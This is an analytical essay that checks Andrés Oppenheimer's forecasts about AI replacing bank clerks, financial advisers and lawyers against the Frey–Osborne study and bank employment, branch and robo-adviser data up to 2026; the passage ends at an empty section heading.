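# Andrés Oppenheimer's predictions for bankers, financial advisers and lawyers under AI

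## The book and how its forecasts were made

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist, for decades a foreign-affairs columnist at the Miami Herald and a presenter on CNN en Español. In 2018 he published *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (roughly, "Every man for himself!"), a book about which jobs robots and artificial intelligence would take over and which would stay with people. Ezra E. Fitz's English translation, *The Robots Are Coming!*, came out on 30 April 2019. Chapter 4 covers bankers and financial advisers, and Chapter 5 covers lawyers, accountants and insurers.

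Oppenheimer describes his method in the prologue. As in three earlier books, he travelled to leading research centres, interviewed the people he calls the gurus of the subject, and then drew his own conclusions. He began at Oxford and went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea and Israel, among other places. He built no forecasting model, so nearly every number in the book comes from somebody else. The most important one, that 47% of jobs are at risk, comes from Oxford.

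### The Oxford study

At Oxford he met Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, an engineer who works on machine learning. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they had tried to estimate how many existing jobs computers could take over. They studied occupations, meaning whole jobs such as "loan officer", which are made up of many tasks, such as checking an application form. Their data came from O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills of American occupations.

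First, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the task lists of 70 occupations and used their judgement to label each occupation by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the computer-controlled equipment of the day could perform all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

Next they took nine O\*NET ratings for every occupation, chosen to measure what machines found difficult. Three concern dexterity and cramped workspaces, two concern originality and artistic skill, and four concern social abilities such as negotiation and persuasion. They then trained an algorithm on the 70 labelled cases to learn how the labels vary with the ratings, and applied it to all 702 occupations in their data. For each occupation the algorithm estimates a hidden quantity *f*, which can take any value, and converts it into a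 probability between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives an automation probability of 0.5, an *f* of 4 gives 0.98, and an *f* of −3.3 gives about 0.035. Finally, Frey and Osborne counted how many Americans worked in each occupation in 2010. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of the workforce, those between 0.3 and 0.7 made up 19%, and those below 0.3 made up 33%.

Frey and Osborne tested the algorithm by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different splits. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That is good evidence that the hand labels follow a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* makes the related objection that a pool of opinions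 gives a sound estimate only if its members don't all err in the same direction, and argues that Frey and Osborne would have done better to include the jobs on which experts disagree.

These are the scores from the appendix for the occupations that matter here, beside the figures that Oppenheimer gives in chapter 1.

| Occupation | Hand label | Automation probability | Risk band | Oppenheimer's figure |
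|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | none | 0.98 | high | – |
| Loan officers | 1 | 0.98 | high | 98% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 0.94 | high | 96% |
| Personal financial advisers | none | 0.58 | medium | – |
| Judges and magistrates | 0 | 0.40 | medium | – |
| Financial analysts | none | 0.23 | low | – |
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 | low | – |

Four of the seven occupations were among the 70 labelled by hand, so the scores of 0.98 for loan officers and 0.035 for lawyers partly reflect the researchers' own opinions. The algorithm's score could still differ from the label. Osborne told Oppenheimer that the team had put waitresses among the safest workers but that the algorithm gave a different result. The appendix confirms this, listing waiters and waitresses with a label of 0 and a score of 0.94.

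Oppenheimer's figures are close to the originals for the professions in the table and looser elsewhere. For example, he puts librarians at 99%, but their figure in the appendix is 0.65 (library *technicians* are at 0.99). He also writes that the researchers fed the algorithm examples of jobs that automation was already displacing, when they fed it their own judgements of which jobs machines could do. His choice of examples distorts the study more, because he lists only occupations between 99% and 96%. He doesn't mention in chapter 1 that lawyers ranked among the occupations least open to automation in the same study, and he writes in a subheading there that robots will be lawyers and even judges.

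### From "could" to "will"

A teller's score of 0.98 is the algorithm's estimate of the probability that machines could take over the occupation completely. It does not mean that 98% of tellers will lose their jobs, or that software can do 98% of a teller's work. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," Frey and Osborne wrote in *The Future of Employment*. They said they had left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, political resistance, and cases where software takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others. The only timeframe they gave was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

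Oppenheimer's wording of the 47% forecast varies. He opens the prologue with 47% of jobs *at risk* over the next 15 or 20 years, writes a few pages later that 47% of current jobs *will disappear* in the coming years, and writes at the start of chapter 1 that they *could* disappear. When he pressed the two researchers on whether the ranking was exaggerated, they replied with the history of farming, which by his figures employed 60% of Americans in 1850 and 2% at the start of this century. He found this a good point and added examples of his own, such as Siri and the navigation app Waze, which would have sounded mad to him ten years earlier. Such examples show only that surprising things happen, and don't help predict whether loan officers or judges will disappear next.

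According to an impact case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers used the study's method, and the OECD, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund built on it.

Frey and Osborne have since revised parts of their study. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a 2023 reappraisal, they describe the 47% as jobs "exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics. They concede that language models, AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and draft documents, could already do social and creative tasks they once thought safe. They now argue that if someone can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it too, while long relationships that depend on meeting in person will stay with people. They expected companies to hold back from using the models where mistakes have serious consequences,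 because the models still invented facts. They also thought such systems might not get much better than the models of the day, but they were wrong. Later models are far more capable than GPT-4, the strongest one they discussed.

They were less pessimistic about employment than their reputation suggests. Automating a job like copy-editing "does not necessarily mean fewer jobs", they wrote, since cheaper books might create work elsewhere in publishing. They compared language models to satellite navigation in taxis. Once any driver could find any street, Uber let newcomers in. Existing drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% in the cities Uber entered, but the number of jobs did not fall. Professions that depend on scarce expertise could likewise keep their jobs but earn less.

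### Sandberg's rule

Oppenheimer also got a rule of thumb from Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Sandberg told him, half joking, that a machine can do any job you can easily explain, and no others. Oppenheimer restates this more exactly, saying that an algorithm or a robot will replace you sooner or later if you can give someone a detailed list of what you do and most of the list is predictable.

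A loan clerk fits the rule well because the job can be explained in one sentence. The clerk records the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, checks that the documents are complete, compares the figures with the lender's limits, and approves the loan, refuses it or passes the case to a superior. A new employee could work from a longer version of this explanation.

A trial lawyer has to decide whether a nervous witness will help or hurt the case, when to stop a cross-examination, and whether the other side's settlement offer is a bluff. Good trial lawyers can say what they decided but often can't fully explain how, so they are safe under Sandberg's rule. But they also look up precedents and sort through boxes of documents, and those tasks are easy to explain. The rule therefore works better for tasks than for occupations. Frey and Osborne similarly expected in 2013 that automated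 legal research would complement lawyers' work in the medium term, even as it threatened their assistants.

Being easy to explain is still a fair sign that a task is exposed to automation, but the second half of the rule, that tasks nobody can explain are safe, is no longer reliable. It held when programmers had to write down every instruction. Machine learning systems infer patterns from examples, so nobody has to explain to a language model how to write a persuasive paragraph.

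### Why losing a task need not mean losing the job

Suppose software does take over part of a job. What happens to employment depends on a simple product:

hours of work = units of service sold × hours per unit

If lawyers in a region draw up 10,000 wills a year and spend four hours on each, the work takes 40,000 hours, or 25 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. If software then halves the time per will and people still want 10,000 wills, the work shrinks to 20,000 hours and half the jobs go. But if wills become cheaper and people order 20,000 of them, lawyers using the same software still work 40,000 hours and all 25 jobs remain.

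Whether demand doubles depends on its elasticity, meaning how strongly buyers respond to price. If the price falls in step with the hours, an elasticity of exactly 1 keeps employment level, because halving the price doubles sales. Employment falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. If law firms keep part of the saving and cut the price by only a quarter, the elasticity has to be about 2.4 for sales to double. Demand also has natural limits, since many adults have no will but hardly anyone needs several.

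The standard real-world example is the cash machine. American Action Forum cites the economist James Bessen's finding that teller employment grew after banks introduced the machines, although many people had expected them to put tellers out of work. An average urban branch had needed about 21 tellers. Cash machines reduced that number, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. This example shows that the effect is real, but not that it lasts, because it depended on customers continuing to want branches.

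Frey and Osborne's scores don't account for demand. Oppenheimer sometimes does, as when he reports Citigroup's view that cheap automated advice would bring in clients who had never had an adviser. But he often concludes that people will lose their jobs simply because software can do their work.

### Whose forecasts these are

Oppenheimer drew on a fairly narrow circle of sources for the two chapters. For banking, he relied on Citigroup, the consultancies EY, PwC, McKinsey and Accenture, a former head of Barclays, and founders of financial software companies. For law, he relied on professors and the people behind the legal software of Ross Intelligence, the consumer service DoNotPay and the dispute-resolution company Modria. He interviewed some sources himself, including Karl Meekings of EY and John Garvey of PwC. He took other material from the press, such as the forecasts that Daniel Nadler,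 founder of the financial-analysis company Kensho, gave to the New York Times.

Many of these people had a commercial interest in their forecasts. A founder who predicts that software will do the work of bankers or judges is also advertising the software, and consultancies earn fees from banks that want to prepare for upheaval. This doesn't make their forecasts wrong, and their interests didn't all favor the same prediction. Nadler expected between a third and a half of finance workers to lose their jobs within a decade, while Jon Stein, who founded the automated investment service Betterment, said technology would "absolutely not" replace financial advisers. The law professors had less to gain, although one of them, Josias Dewey of the University of Miami, had founded a legal technology company.

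In chapter 4, Oppenheimer quotes no teller or loan clerk on what the work involves, which is a real gap if his argument depends on how much of it is routine. The reviewer of *The Robots Are Coming!* for the New York Journal of Books remarked that few workers appear as interview subjects anywhere in the book. The reviewer praises the reporting as solid but finds little evidence for the hopeful ending, in which automation eventually makes the world better. The endorsements on the publisher's page are warmer but less independent, since one is from Frey, whose study Oppenheimer uses to frame the book.

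Judging these forecasts requires knowing who made each one and when, what deadline they set, and whether they were talking about tasks or jobs. Antony Jenkins, the former Barclays chief, made a forecast in 2015 about the number of branches and employees in ten years, so its deadline has already passed. The law professors John McGinnis and Russell Pearce wrote in 2014 that within 10 to 15 years computers would routinely produce the first draft of most legal documents. That forecast is about a task, and it could come true without any lawyer losing work. The 47% forecast has a vaguer deadline. Oppenheimer's "15 or 20 years" ends between 2028 and 2033 if counted from the study, or between 2033 and 2038 if counted from his own book. His own conclusion about bankers is vaguer still. He writes at the end of chapter 4 that there will still be bankers, but very different ones and "probably" fewer.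 He gives no number or date, so only the direction of that forecast can be tested.

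## Bank branches, clerks and fintech rivals

Oppenheimer's chapter on bankers begins in Tokyo, where a robot called Pepper greeted him in a branch of Mizuho, one of Japan's largest banks. Pepper was about 1.2 metres tall and had a tablet on its chest. It told him to take a number, asked him some questions about insurance, and sent him to a desk at the back to ask an employee about a particular policy. Oppenheimer thought Pepper had done half the work of a receptionist and an insurance salesman, but he saw a greater threat to bank jobs in customers no longer coming to the branch.

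### How a branch loses its purpose

In Oppenheimer's account, the process starts with people paying bills and moving money on their phones, which gives them fewer reasons to visit a branch. He cites a 2015 Accenture survey in which the average American customer dealt with the bank about 17 times a month, 15 of them without human contact. Phone and card payments also reduce the need for cash, and therefore for counters and cash machines. But branches still cost about as much to run. Jonathan Larsen, global head of consumer banking at Citigroup, put branches and their staff at 60% to 65% of costs for banks with large networks, so a bank that needs to save money will look for savings there early.

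Clerks lose their work in much the same way. A customer who types an address and a salary into an app does the data entry a clerk used to do, and software can check whether the form is complete. Larsen estimated that 60% to 70% of bank employees did manual processing of some kind. He said these jobs could disappear or evolve.

Branch closures were well under way when Oppenheimer wrote. Between 2004 and 2014 the number of branches per 100,000 people fell by 56% in the Netherlands, 44% in Denmark and 13% in Britain. Windsor, a town of 6,200 people in New York State, lost its last bank in 2017, and about 1,100 American towns were in the same position.

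### The forecasts

In November 2015 Jenkins, the former Barclays chief, argued that competition from online rivals would make it harder for traditional banks to earn the profits their shareholders demanded, and would eventually force the big banks to automate. He forecast that the number of branches and financial-industry staff could then fall by 50% within ten years, or by at least 20% in a milder scenario. Citi's analysts agreed in 2016 that the number of branches might halve in some European markets, but thought it too simple to expect this everywhere. Citi also forecast that American and European banks would lose about 1.8 million employees in ten years. Oppenheimer wrote that Jenkins may have been right.

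Garvey, of PwC, told Oppenheimer that administrative clerks, who reconcile accounts and fill in loan applications, made up almost 30% of the workforce at most retail banks, and that one data analyst would probably replace every 20 of them. Garvey set no deadline. In a bank with 1,000 employees, 15 analysts would replace 300 clerks, for a net loss of 285 jobs. The share of clerks affects this total far more than the exact ratio does. One analyst for every 10 clerks would still mean a loss of 270 jobs, but if the bank could do without the 60% of staff in Larsen's lower estimate, Garvey's ratio would mean a loss of 570.

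### Branches closed faster than jobs disappeared

The ten years that Jenkins and Citi allowed for their predictions are now over. FRED's *Balance Sheet* (2026), a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database, gives the number of full-time-equivalent employees at insured American banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, surveys bank offices every year. The European Central Bank's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026) cover the same 27 countries as the 2020 figures that the Debrecen Sun reprinted. Finextra's *ECB data reveals decline in physical bank offices across the EU* has a longer series for the euro area.

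| | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank employees | 2,033,727 (end of 2015) | 2,047,142 (end of 2025) | +0.7% |
| US bank offices | about 90,000 (2017, implied by Oppenheimer's figures) | over 76,000 (June 2025) | about −15% |
| EU bank offices | 143,158 (end of 2020) | 122,889 (end of 2025) | −14% |
| Euro-area bank offices | about 186,000 (2008) | about 109,000 (2022) | −41% |
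| Euro-area bank employees | about 2.24 million (2008) | about 1.75 million (2022) | −22% |

Jenkins was wrong about American bank staff. Even his milder scenario would have left about 1.63 million employees at the end of 2025, over 400,000 fewer than banks actually had. The number fell by 82,000, or about 4%, between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Language models spread in those years, but banks also shrink for older reasons, such as mergers, and the national total doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

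Jenkins did better on branches. Oppenheimer, citing *The Economist*, wrote that American banks had closed more than 10,000 branches, over 10% of the total, between 2008 and 2017. That implies roughly 100,000 branches in 2008 and 90,000 in 2017. The 2025 count is about 24% below the 2008 figure and 15% below the 2017 figure, so the fall since 2015 is between those percentages, around the bottom of Jenkins's range.

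The number of bank branches has probably fallen further in Europe, though Britain's exit from the EU complicates a ten-year comparison. Marion Fontana, in *Number of bank branches and employees continues to fall, says EBF*, gave the European Banking Federation's figure of 189,270 EU branches in 2016, after more than 9,000 closures that year. The total has fallen 38%, from about 198,000 at the end of 2015 to 122,889, but part of that drop comes from no longer counting Britain's branches. The true fall is smaller, and well short of half. Closures have also slowed. The average fall across member states was 8.62% in 2020 and, by the European Central Bank's figures, 3.41% in 2024, while the EU total fell by 2.62% in 2025. At the average pace of the last five years, halving the number of branches would take about 23 years.

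Citi's forecast of 1.8 million lost jobs was far too high. The European Central Bank's *EU structural financial indicators* (2016) put EU bank staff at around 2.86 million in 2015, including Britain. The American figure brings the total to about 4.9 million, so Citi expected more than a third of these jobs to disappear. Since American employment hardly changed, European banks would have had to cut over 60% of their staff for the forecast to come true. Euro-area banks lost about 490,000 employees in the 14 years to 2022, and EU staff numbers fell by only 0.8% in 2025.

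Oppenheimer may have relied too much on layoffs as a guide to bank employment. He reports that the largest American and European banks dismissed almost 100,000 employees in 2015, but total bank employment fell that year by about 24,000 in the EU and 14,000 in the United States. Some of the dismissed employees may have worked on other continents, but banks were also hiring. The job cuts that banks now announce and attribute to AI need the same caution, because they are plans, often spread over several years, and don't account for new hires.

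Total employment can also stay flat while the mix of jobs changes. A bank that replaced 300 clerks with 300 engineers and compliance officers would report the same number of employees. So the American figures don't rule out Garvey's view that clerks' jobs would disappear, but they make it very unlikely that banks in general replaced clerks at anything close to one new employee for every 20 and hired nobody else.

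### Cash

Oppenheimer's best evidence for the decline of cash came from the Nordic countries. In Sweden, cash made up about 2% of the money moving through the economy, compared with 7.7% in the United States and 10% in the average European country. More than half the branches of the main Swedish banks no longer took cash deposits. Danish banks held so little cash that robberies fell from 21 in 2014 to 14 in 2015, and an official of the Danish bankers' association told Oppenheimer that some robbers had left practically empty-handed.

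Anette Broløs, who ran a financial technology research centre in Copenhagen, told Oppenheimer in April 2016 that cash would probably disappear completely from Denmark over the next decade. That decade is over, and Danes still have notes and coins. Cash use has declined, as she expected, but eliminating it is harder than the first part of the decline because the people who still depend on cash often have no easy alternative. In American Banker's *AI's Disruption of Banking Is Inevitable*, Christine Duhaime, a Canadian financial-crime lawyer, listed some of them: elderly and visually impaired customers, people without a smartphone or computer, and workers who are paid in cash and need somewhere to deposit it. Governments have reasons to protect these people even when banks would save money by dropping them. Since 2021, for instance, Swedish law has required the largest banks to keep offering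 cash withdrawals and deposits.

### Would Latin America follow?

Latin American banks were still hiring when Oppenheimer wrote. Their staff grew from 690,000 in 2009 to a million in 2014, according to Citi, while many people in the region still had no bank account. Oppenheimer expected the hiring to be temporary. He wrote that in ten years or less, so by 2028, many more Latin Americans would have accounts and use them online, and the region would "inevitably" follow richer countries.

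Chilean bank employment was already falling when the book came out. The sociologist Giorgio Boccardo, in *Automatización de la banca chilena*, combined official statistics with 36 interviews at a large Chilean bank and eight years of fieldwork with a bank workers' union. He found that total employment had been falling since 2015 without an economic crisis like those that accompanied the declines of 1997 and 2008. Chilean banks cut 807 jobs and 87 offices in 2017 and 2018. These numbers are small, and BancoEstado, the state-owned bank, had only just begun to follow its private competitors. The figures support Oppenheimer's forecast for Chile but don't settle whether it holds for poorer countries, where banks have more people still to reach.

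Earlier waves of technology had also removed tasks from Chilean banks. Each time, according to Boccardo, the growth of consumer credit and of private spending on health and education created more bank work than the machines took away. From 2015, this demand effect was no longer strong enough to make up for the lost work. Boccardo still didn't expect banks without workers. He pointed to the cost of the technology compared with the low wages of the women who do much of the work, to rules such as the one requiring security guards, to union resistance, and to customers' need to trust the institution.

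Oppenheimer found more hopeful examples in two ventures of the state-owned Banco de Costa Rica. Banco Tucán started in late 2016 with 620 agents, owners of grocery shops, hardware stores, restaurants and workshops who offered banking services for a commission. It also sent bankers out on motorcycles to meet farm workers before dawn. Banco Kristal, founded in December 2015, served only women, in "stores" with small tables and a play area for children. It attracted 55,000 customers in its first year, twice as many as planned, and hoped to grow from six stores to 60 by 2020. Oppenheimer admitted it was too early to judge how Kristal would do in the long run.

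He presents both as examples of banks finding new customers, which they are. But Tucán also shows how a bank can grow without hiring tellers. The shopkeeper still does the teller's work of taking the deposit and counting the money, but the bank doesn't have to pay for a branch or a teller's salary.

### The rivals

Fintech companies offer payments, loans or investments through software, often without being banks. Oppenheimer calls many of them "virtual banks", a term he uses both for online-only banks, which have a licence but no branches, and for investment and lending websites that have no banking licence. The term blurs an important difference. As Duhaime argued in American Banker, a fintech company needs a partner bank to reach the financial system, so it can displace banks only as far as banks and regulators allow. She saw AI as the bigger threat to tellers and branches.

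Peer-to-peer lending was the most developed challenge to banks. Platforms such as LendingClub took applications for loans of $1,000 to $40,000, assessed each borrower's credit risk online, and offered the loans to investors in notes of $50. An investor with $5,000 could lend to 100 people, so one complete default would cost $50, or 1% of the investment. The platform collected the monthly repayments, kept a fee and passed on the rest. Spreading the money protects investors well against a single default, but much less against a recession, when many borrowers stop paying at once.

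Online lending platforms had about 1% of the American consumer loan market, and Oppenheimer wrote that they would soon have 8%, worth $254 billion. He also noted that in 2016 LendingClub's board dismissed its founder, Renaud Laplanche, over alleged irregularities, and its competitor Prosper cut a quarter of its staff. Observers disagreed about whether traditional banks would buy the platforms or the platforms would eventually destroy the banks.

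Some of the best-known peer-to-peer lending platforms became banks. LendingClub bought a bank in 2021. Zopa, the British company that pioneered the business in 2005, obtained a full banking licence in 2020 and closed its peer-to-peer service the following year. A bank can lend out its customers' deposits, which are usually cheaper and steadier than money from investors, who may leave after bad news. In China, where Oppenheimer had described a massive move to peer-to-peer platforms, regulators had shut down the business by the end of 2020. Even in Oppenheimer's account, pension funds and other institutions were already taking over from individual lenders.

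Crowdfunding, in which many people each put a small sum into a project, was never much of a threat to bank lending. Oppenheimer's example is Rafael Atijas, a Uruguayan who raised $65,000 on Kickstarter to make three-string guitars for children. His backers were mostly ordering guitars in advance, which is useful for an inventor but doesn't help someone who needs to pay off a credit card.

Oppenheimer thought blockchain might become the main disruptive force in banking and could even end banks in their current form. A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers. When someone pays in a digital currency such as bitcoin, these computers check the transaction and add it to the record as part of a group of transactions, called a block. The two sides therefore don't need a bank to vouch for the payment.

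Salim Ismail, a founder of the technology institute Singularity University, greatly overstated the system's security when he told Oppenheimer that it left no possibility of fraud, lost data or hacking. Keeping many copies makes it hard to alter an old entry, but it doesn't help a customer who loses the code to an account or sends money to a swindler. Oppenheimer also quotes doubters, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who wanted bitcoin banned.

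Ismail also made the chapter's boldest forecast, saying in January 2017 that consumer banking as we know it would vanish in about a decade, just as online music had bankrupted the record companies. Oppenheimer called this "somewhat" bold. With weeks left in that decade, American banking is in good health. The FDIC reported bank profits of $80.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), 36 of the roughly 4,200 insured institutions merged with other banks and only one failed. Bank lending was 6.8% higher than a year earlier, led partly by loans to financial companies that don't take deposits, so banks are financing some of their own competitors. The comparison with music was also weak, since Oppenheimer's own chapter on entertainment cites a 2016 Goldman Sachs report on how streaming was driving the music industry's comeback.

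### The work that was supposed to remain

Oppenheimer expected some bank branches to survive. These would have armchairs and art on the walls, and customers would drink coffee with an adviser instead of queuing at a counter. Other branches would shrink to kiosks with a cash machine and a video link. The banks' data analysts would look for customers in social media and shopping records. PwC imagined a bank that noticed a customer walking into a car dealership and messaged them that their loan was already approved. Karl Meekings of EY expected technology departments to add the most jobs.

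Some of this was happening in Chile. Boccardo describes branches that had turned into "Work Cafés", where small business owners could find a desk, advice and finance. But the work that remained was often less independent than Oppenheimer had hoped. He thought call centres would become centres of specialised advice, with better educated staff. Boccardo found chatbots taking over enquiries, and software that prompted phone workers in real time on what tone and emotion to use with a customer. Branch staff who had managed their own clients now received lists of prospects from a data unit at head office. Banks were also gradually replacing head-office programmers and analysts with others whose skills better suited the new systems.

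Meekings gave the most concrete reason to keep human staff. He said customers would always have questions outside the script, and somebody would have to help the robot answer them. His example was a customer who has to sign a form at a branch to open a joint account but is ill in bed, and asks the bank to accept an email because it already has the signature on file. The chatbots of the time needed this kind of help. Duhaime mentions a Swedish bank's app that handled more than 30,000 conversations a month and resolved 78% of the issues, which would leave about 6,600 a month for someone else to resolve.

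Language models have weakened the argument, since they can handle unscripted requests. A model can easily understand what the sick customer needs, but the bank still has to decide whether to waive its signature rule and accept the risk of fraud, and it may want an employee to make that decision. Even so, a bank needs far fewer people to approve exceptions than it once needed to process every form.

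## Robo-advisers and the people who give financial advice

Oppenheimer's sources largely agreed that software would take over clerical work, but disagreed about financial advice. Daniel Nadler of Kensho expected mass job losses in finance. Citi expected the number of American advisers to grow by 27% between 2012 and 2022, and Jon Stein of Betterment thought technology would replace none of them. Oppenheimer suspected Citi was too optimistic, and predicted in a heading that financial advisers would be a luxury for the ultra-rich. Nadler and Stein also had different software in mind. Betterment's manages ordinary people's savings, while Kensho's answered questions for professional analysts.

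### How a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser is software that chooses and maintains an investment portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. Clients typically give their age, their income, what the money is for and when they will need it, and say what they would do if their investments lost a fifth of their value. The software turns the answers into a risk score, and the score into a mix of index funds. These funds are cheap to run because they hold all the shares or bonds on a published list, so nobody has to pick investments.

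In the simplest textbook version, the share of the portfolio that goes into stocks is

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ − r is the extra yearly return that stocks are expected to earn over a safe investment, σ is the typical size of their yearly swings, and γ measures how much the client dislikes risk. If stocks earn 4 percentage points extra and typically swing by 16%, a client with a γ of 2.6 gets 60% in stocks, and a client with twice that γ gets 30%. Commercial services use more kinds of fund and add limits, but they also depend on an estimate of the client's caution. That estimate is hard to get from a questionnaire because many people don't know how they will react to a crash until they live through one.

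The software then keeps the mix on target, which is called rebalancing. Suppose a client puts $6,000 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds, and the stocks rise by 20%. The portfolio is now worth $11,200, and stocks make up 64% of it. The software sells $480 of stocks and buys bonds with the money to restore the 60/40 split.

Many American robo-advisers also sell investments at a loss to reduce the client's tax bill. Betterment's software automatically sells investments that have lost value and puts the money into others with similar risks, according to the trade publication Financial Planning. If a fund that cost $5,000 falls to $4,000, selling it produces a $1,000 loss, which the client can set against a gain elsewhere. At a tax rate of 15%, this saves $150. But the replacement fund cost only $4,000, so the taxable gain will be $1,000 larger when the client sells it. Much of the benefit therefore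 comes from paying tax later.

Oppenheimer calls Betterment and Nutmeg virtual banks in the United States and writes that such companies held about $20 billion in deposits in 2016. Nutmeg was a British company, and neither was a bank. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023), which regulates American investment firms, describes Betterment as an investment advisory firm. The $20 billion was assets under management, the total value of the investments that firms manage for their clients. A bank owes its depositors the full amount they paid in, while an investment portfolio can lose value. Oppenheimer also describes Robinhood as offering commission-free automated investing, but it was then an app on which customers picked their own shares.

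### What the fee buys

According to Oppenheimer, robo-advisers charged about 0.25% of a client's portfolio a year, and traditional banks charged 1%. The effect of this gap grows with time. If $100,000 earns 6% a year before fees, the robo-adviser's client keeps 5.75% and has about $305,900 after 20 years. The bank's client keeps 5% and has about $265,300, which is $40,600 less.

A human adviser can still be worth the higher fee. The bank's client ends up with 13% less money, and someone who sells everything in a crash and buys back after prices have risen 15% also ends up about 13% poorer than someone who did nothing. An adviser who talks a client out of that mistake therefore makes up for roughly 20 years of the extra fee. A client who would have stayed calm anyway gets no such benefit, though the adviser may help with matters that basic robo-advisers don't cover, such as a mortgage or an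 inheritance.

The low fee also makes robo-advice a difficult business. Betterment had 160,000 clients and $5 billion six years after it started. By 2023, according to crypto.news' *Tax service Betterment to pay $9m amid US SEC charges*, it had over 770,000 customers and $34 billion. That is about $44,000 per customer, which brings in $110 a year at 0.25%. A company can survive on that only if it has a great many customers who rarely need to talk to anyone. Several large banks gave up, including JPMorgan, which closed its American robo-adviser in 2024, and Goldman Sachs, which transferred its accounts to Betterment the same year. JPMorgan had also bought Nutmeg, until then an independent robo-adviser, in 2021.

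Oppenheimer also cites a McKinsey estimate that these services could manage $13.5 trillion within "some years". He gives no date, so nobody can say that the deadline has passed, but the figure is about 400 times what Betterment managed in 2023, even after the company had grown almost sevenfold in seven years.

### Kensho and the jobs report

The US Department of Labor publishes its employment figures at 8:30 on the first Friday of most months, and they can move stock, bond and currency prices within seconds. Analysts at Goldman Sachs used to work out by hand what the figures meant for investors. In Oppenheimer's account, Kensho's software had a short summary ready by 8:32, along with 13 forecasts of how various investments would respond. By 8:35 it had checked the figures against dozens of databases and shown the analysts recommendations, which they passed on to clients.

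The software made its forecasts by finding earlier occasions when the employment figures were similar and measuring what each investment did afterwards. If small companies' shares had risen in 14 of 20 such cases, for example, that would be a reason to expect another rise. Analysts could also type in a question, such as how an escalation of the war in Syria would affect a particular oil company. The method works best for events that repeat often. There have been hundreds of monthly jobs reports, but there are far fewer comparable moments in wars, and each differs from the last in ways that may matter more than the similarities. Karl Meekings of EY told Oppenheimer that algorithms forecast less well when something unexpected happens.

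Nadler told the New York Times that such a question would otherwise have taken "days, probably 40 man-hours", from people earning $350,000 to $500,000 a year (quoted in Walk, 2016, *The Robots Are Coming for Investment Bankers, Not Just Truck Drivers*). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is $7,000 to $10,000 per question. The saving is real, but the figure overstates how much work the software replaced, because few questions are worth $10,000 and analysts would have left most of them unasked before Kensho.

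Oppenheimer is inconsistent about who owned Kensho. He writes that Goldman bought part of it in 2014, but soon afterwards says Nadler sold the company to Goldman. The first version is closer to the truth. Goldman was a customer and Kensho's largest investor, according to a New York Times passage reproduced by the Venture Development Center (2017), a Boston business incubator. S&P Global, which sells financial data and credit ratings, bought the whole company and completed the purchase on 9 April 2018 (S&P Global, 2018). It paid $550 million for a business with revenues of about $20 million, according to WatersTechnology's *S&P Global Makes $550 Million Bet on AI with Kensho Buy*, and S&P Global's chief executive said he was buying talent and technology. A company that small could not have eliminated Wall Street's jobs by itself, so Nadler's forecast depended on many others building similar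 tools.

### Goldman Sachs did not shrink

Nadler described three waves of job losses. Administrative staff had gone first, when trading became electronic. Researchers and analysts were next, and employees who dealt with clients would follow within five to ten years as customers moved online. He expected between a third and a half of finance workers to lose their jobs in a decade, and said that Goldman would be "significantly smaller by head count" in ten years. According to Digital.NYC, a New York technology site, the forecast period ends in 2026.

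One part of Goldman did shrink as much as Nadler imagined. MIT Technology Review (2017) reported that the bank's New York share-trading desk had 600 traders in 2000 and two by early 2017, with 200 computer engineers supporting the programs that did the rest of the trading. Even there, the bank needed about one engineer for every three traders it lost, a much higher ratio than the one analyst per 20 clerks that John Garvey of PwC predicted for retail banks.

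Goldman Sachs as a whole grew. Oppenheimer says it had 33,000 employees in 2015, including 9,000 engineers and programmers. Staff numbers rose by 8% that year, according to the bank's *Form 8-K* (2016), so the year-end total was probably nearer 36,000. By the end of September 2026 it was 47,500, according to Butcher's *Goldman Sachs cut some jobs last week. It's that time of year*. That is about 30% more than at the end of 2015, so Nadler was wrong about the direction as well as the size of the change. His broader forecast was also wrong for American banking, where total employment hardly changed.

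Goldman's headcount has recently stopped growing, however. The bank had 48,300 employees in September 2025, when it was about to "constrain headcount growth" and cut a limited number of roles, according to a memo quoted by Fortune (2025), which also mentioned the opportunities AI offered. A year later it had 800 fewer. Butcher reports in *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday why banking careers aren't what they used to be* that the finance chief, Denis Coleman, told investors in October 2026 that the firm should not need to add staff at the same rate as before to grow. Pay took 37.5% of revenue in 2015 and, according to the same article, 27.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

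AI is only one possible reason, since good markets can also raise revenue faster than pay. Goldman's revenue from equities financing, which includes lending to investors, was 96% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Coleman attributed this mostly to the firm's financial resources and its appetite for risk. Lending an investor twice as much doesn't require twice as many bankers. Still, Nadler's forecast would look better if he had predicted that Goldman would be able to increase revenue without adding staff.

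### Advisers and analysts

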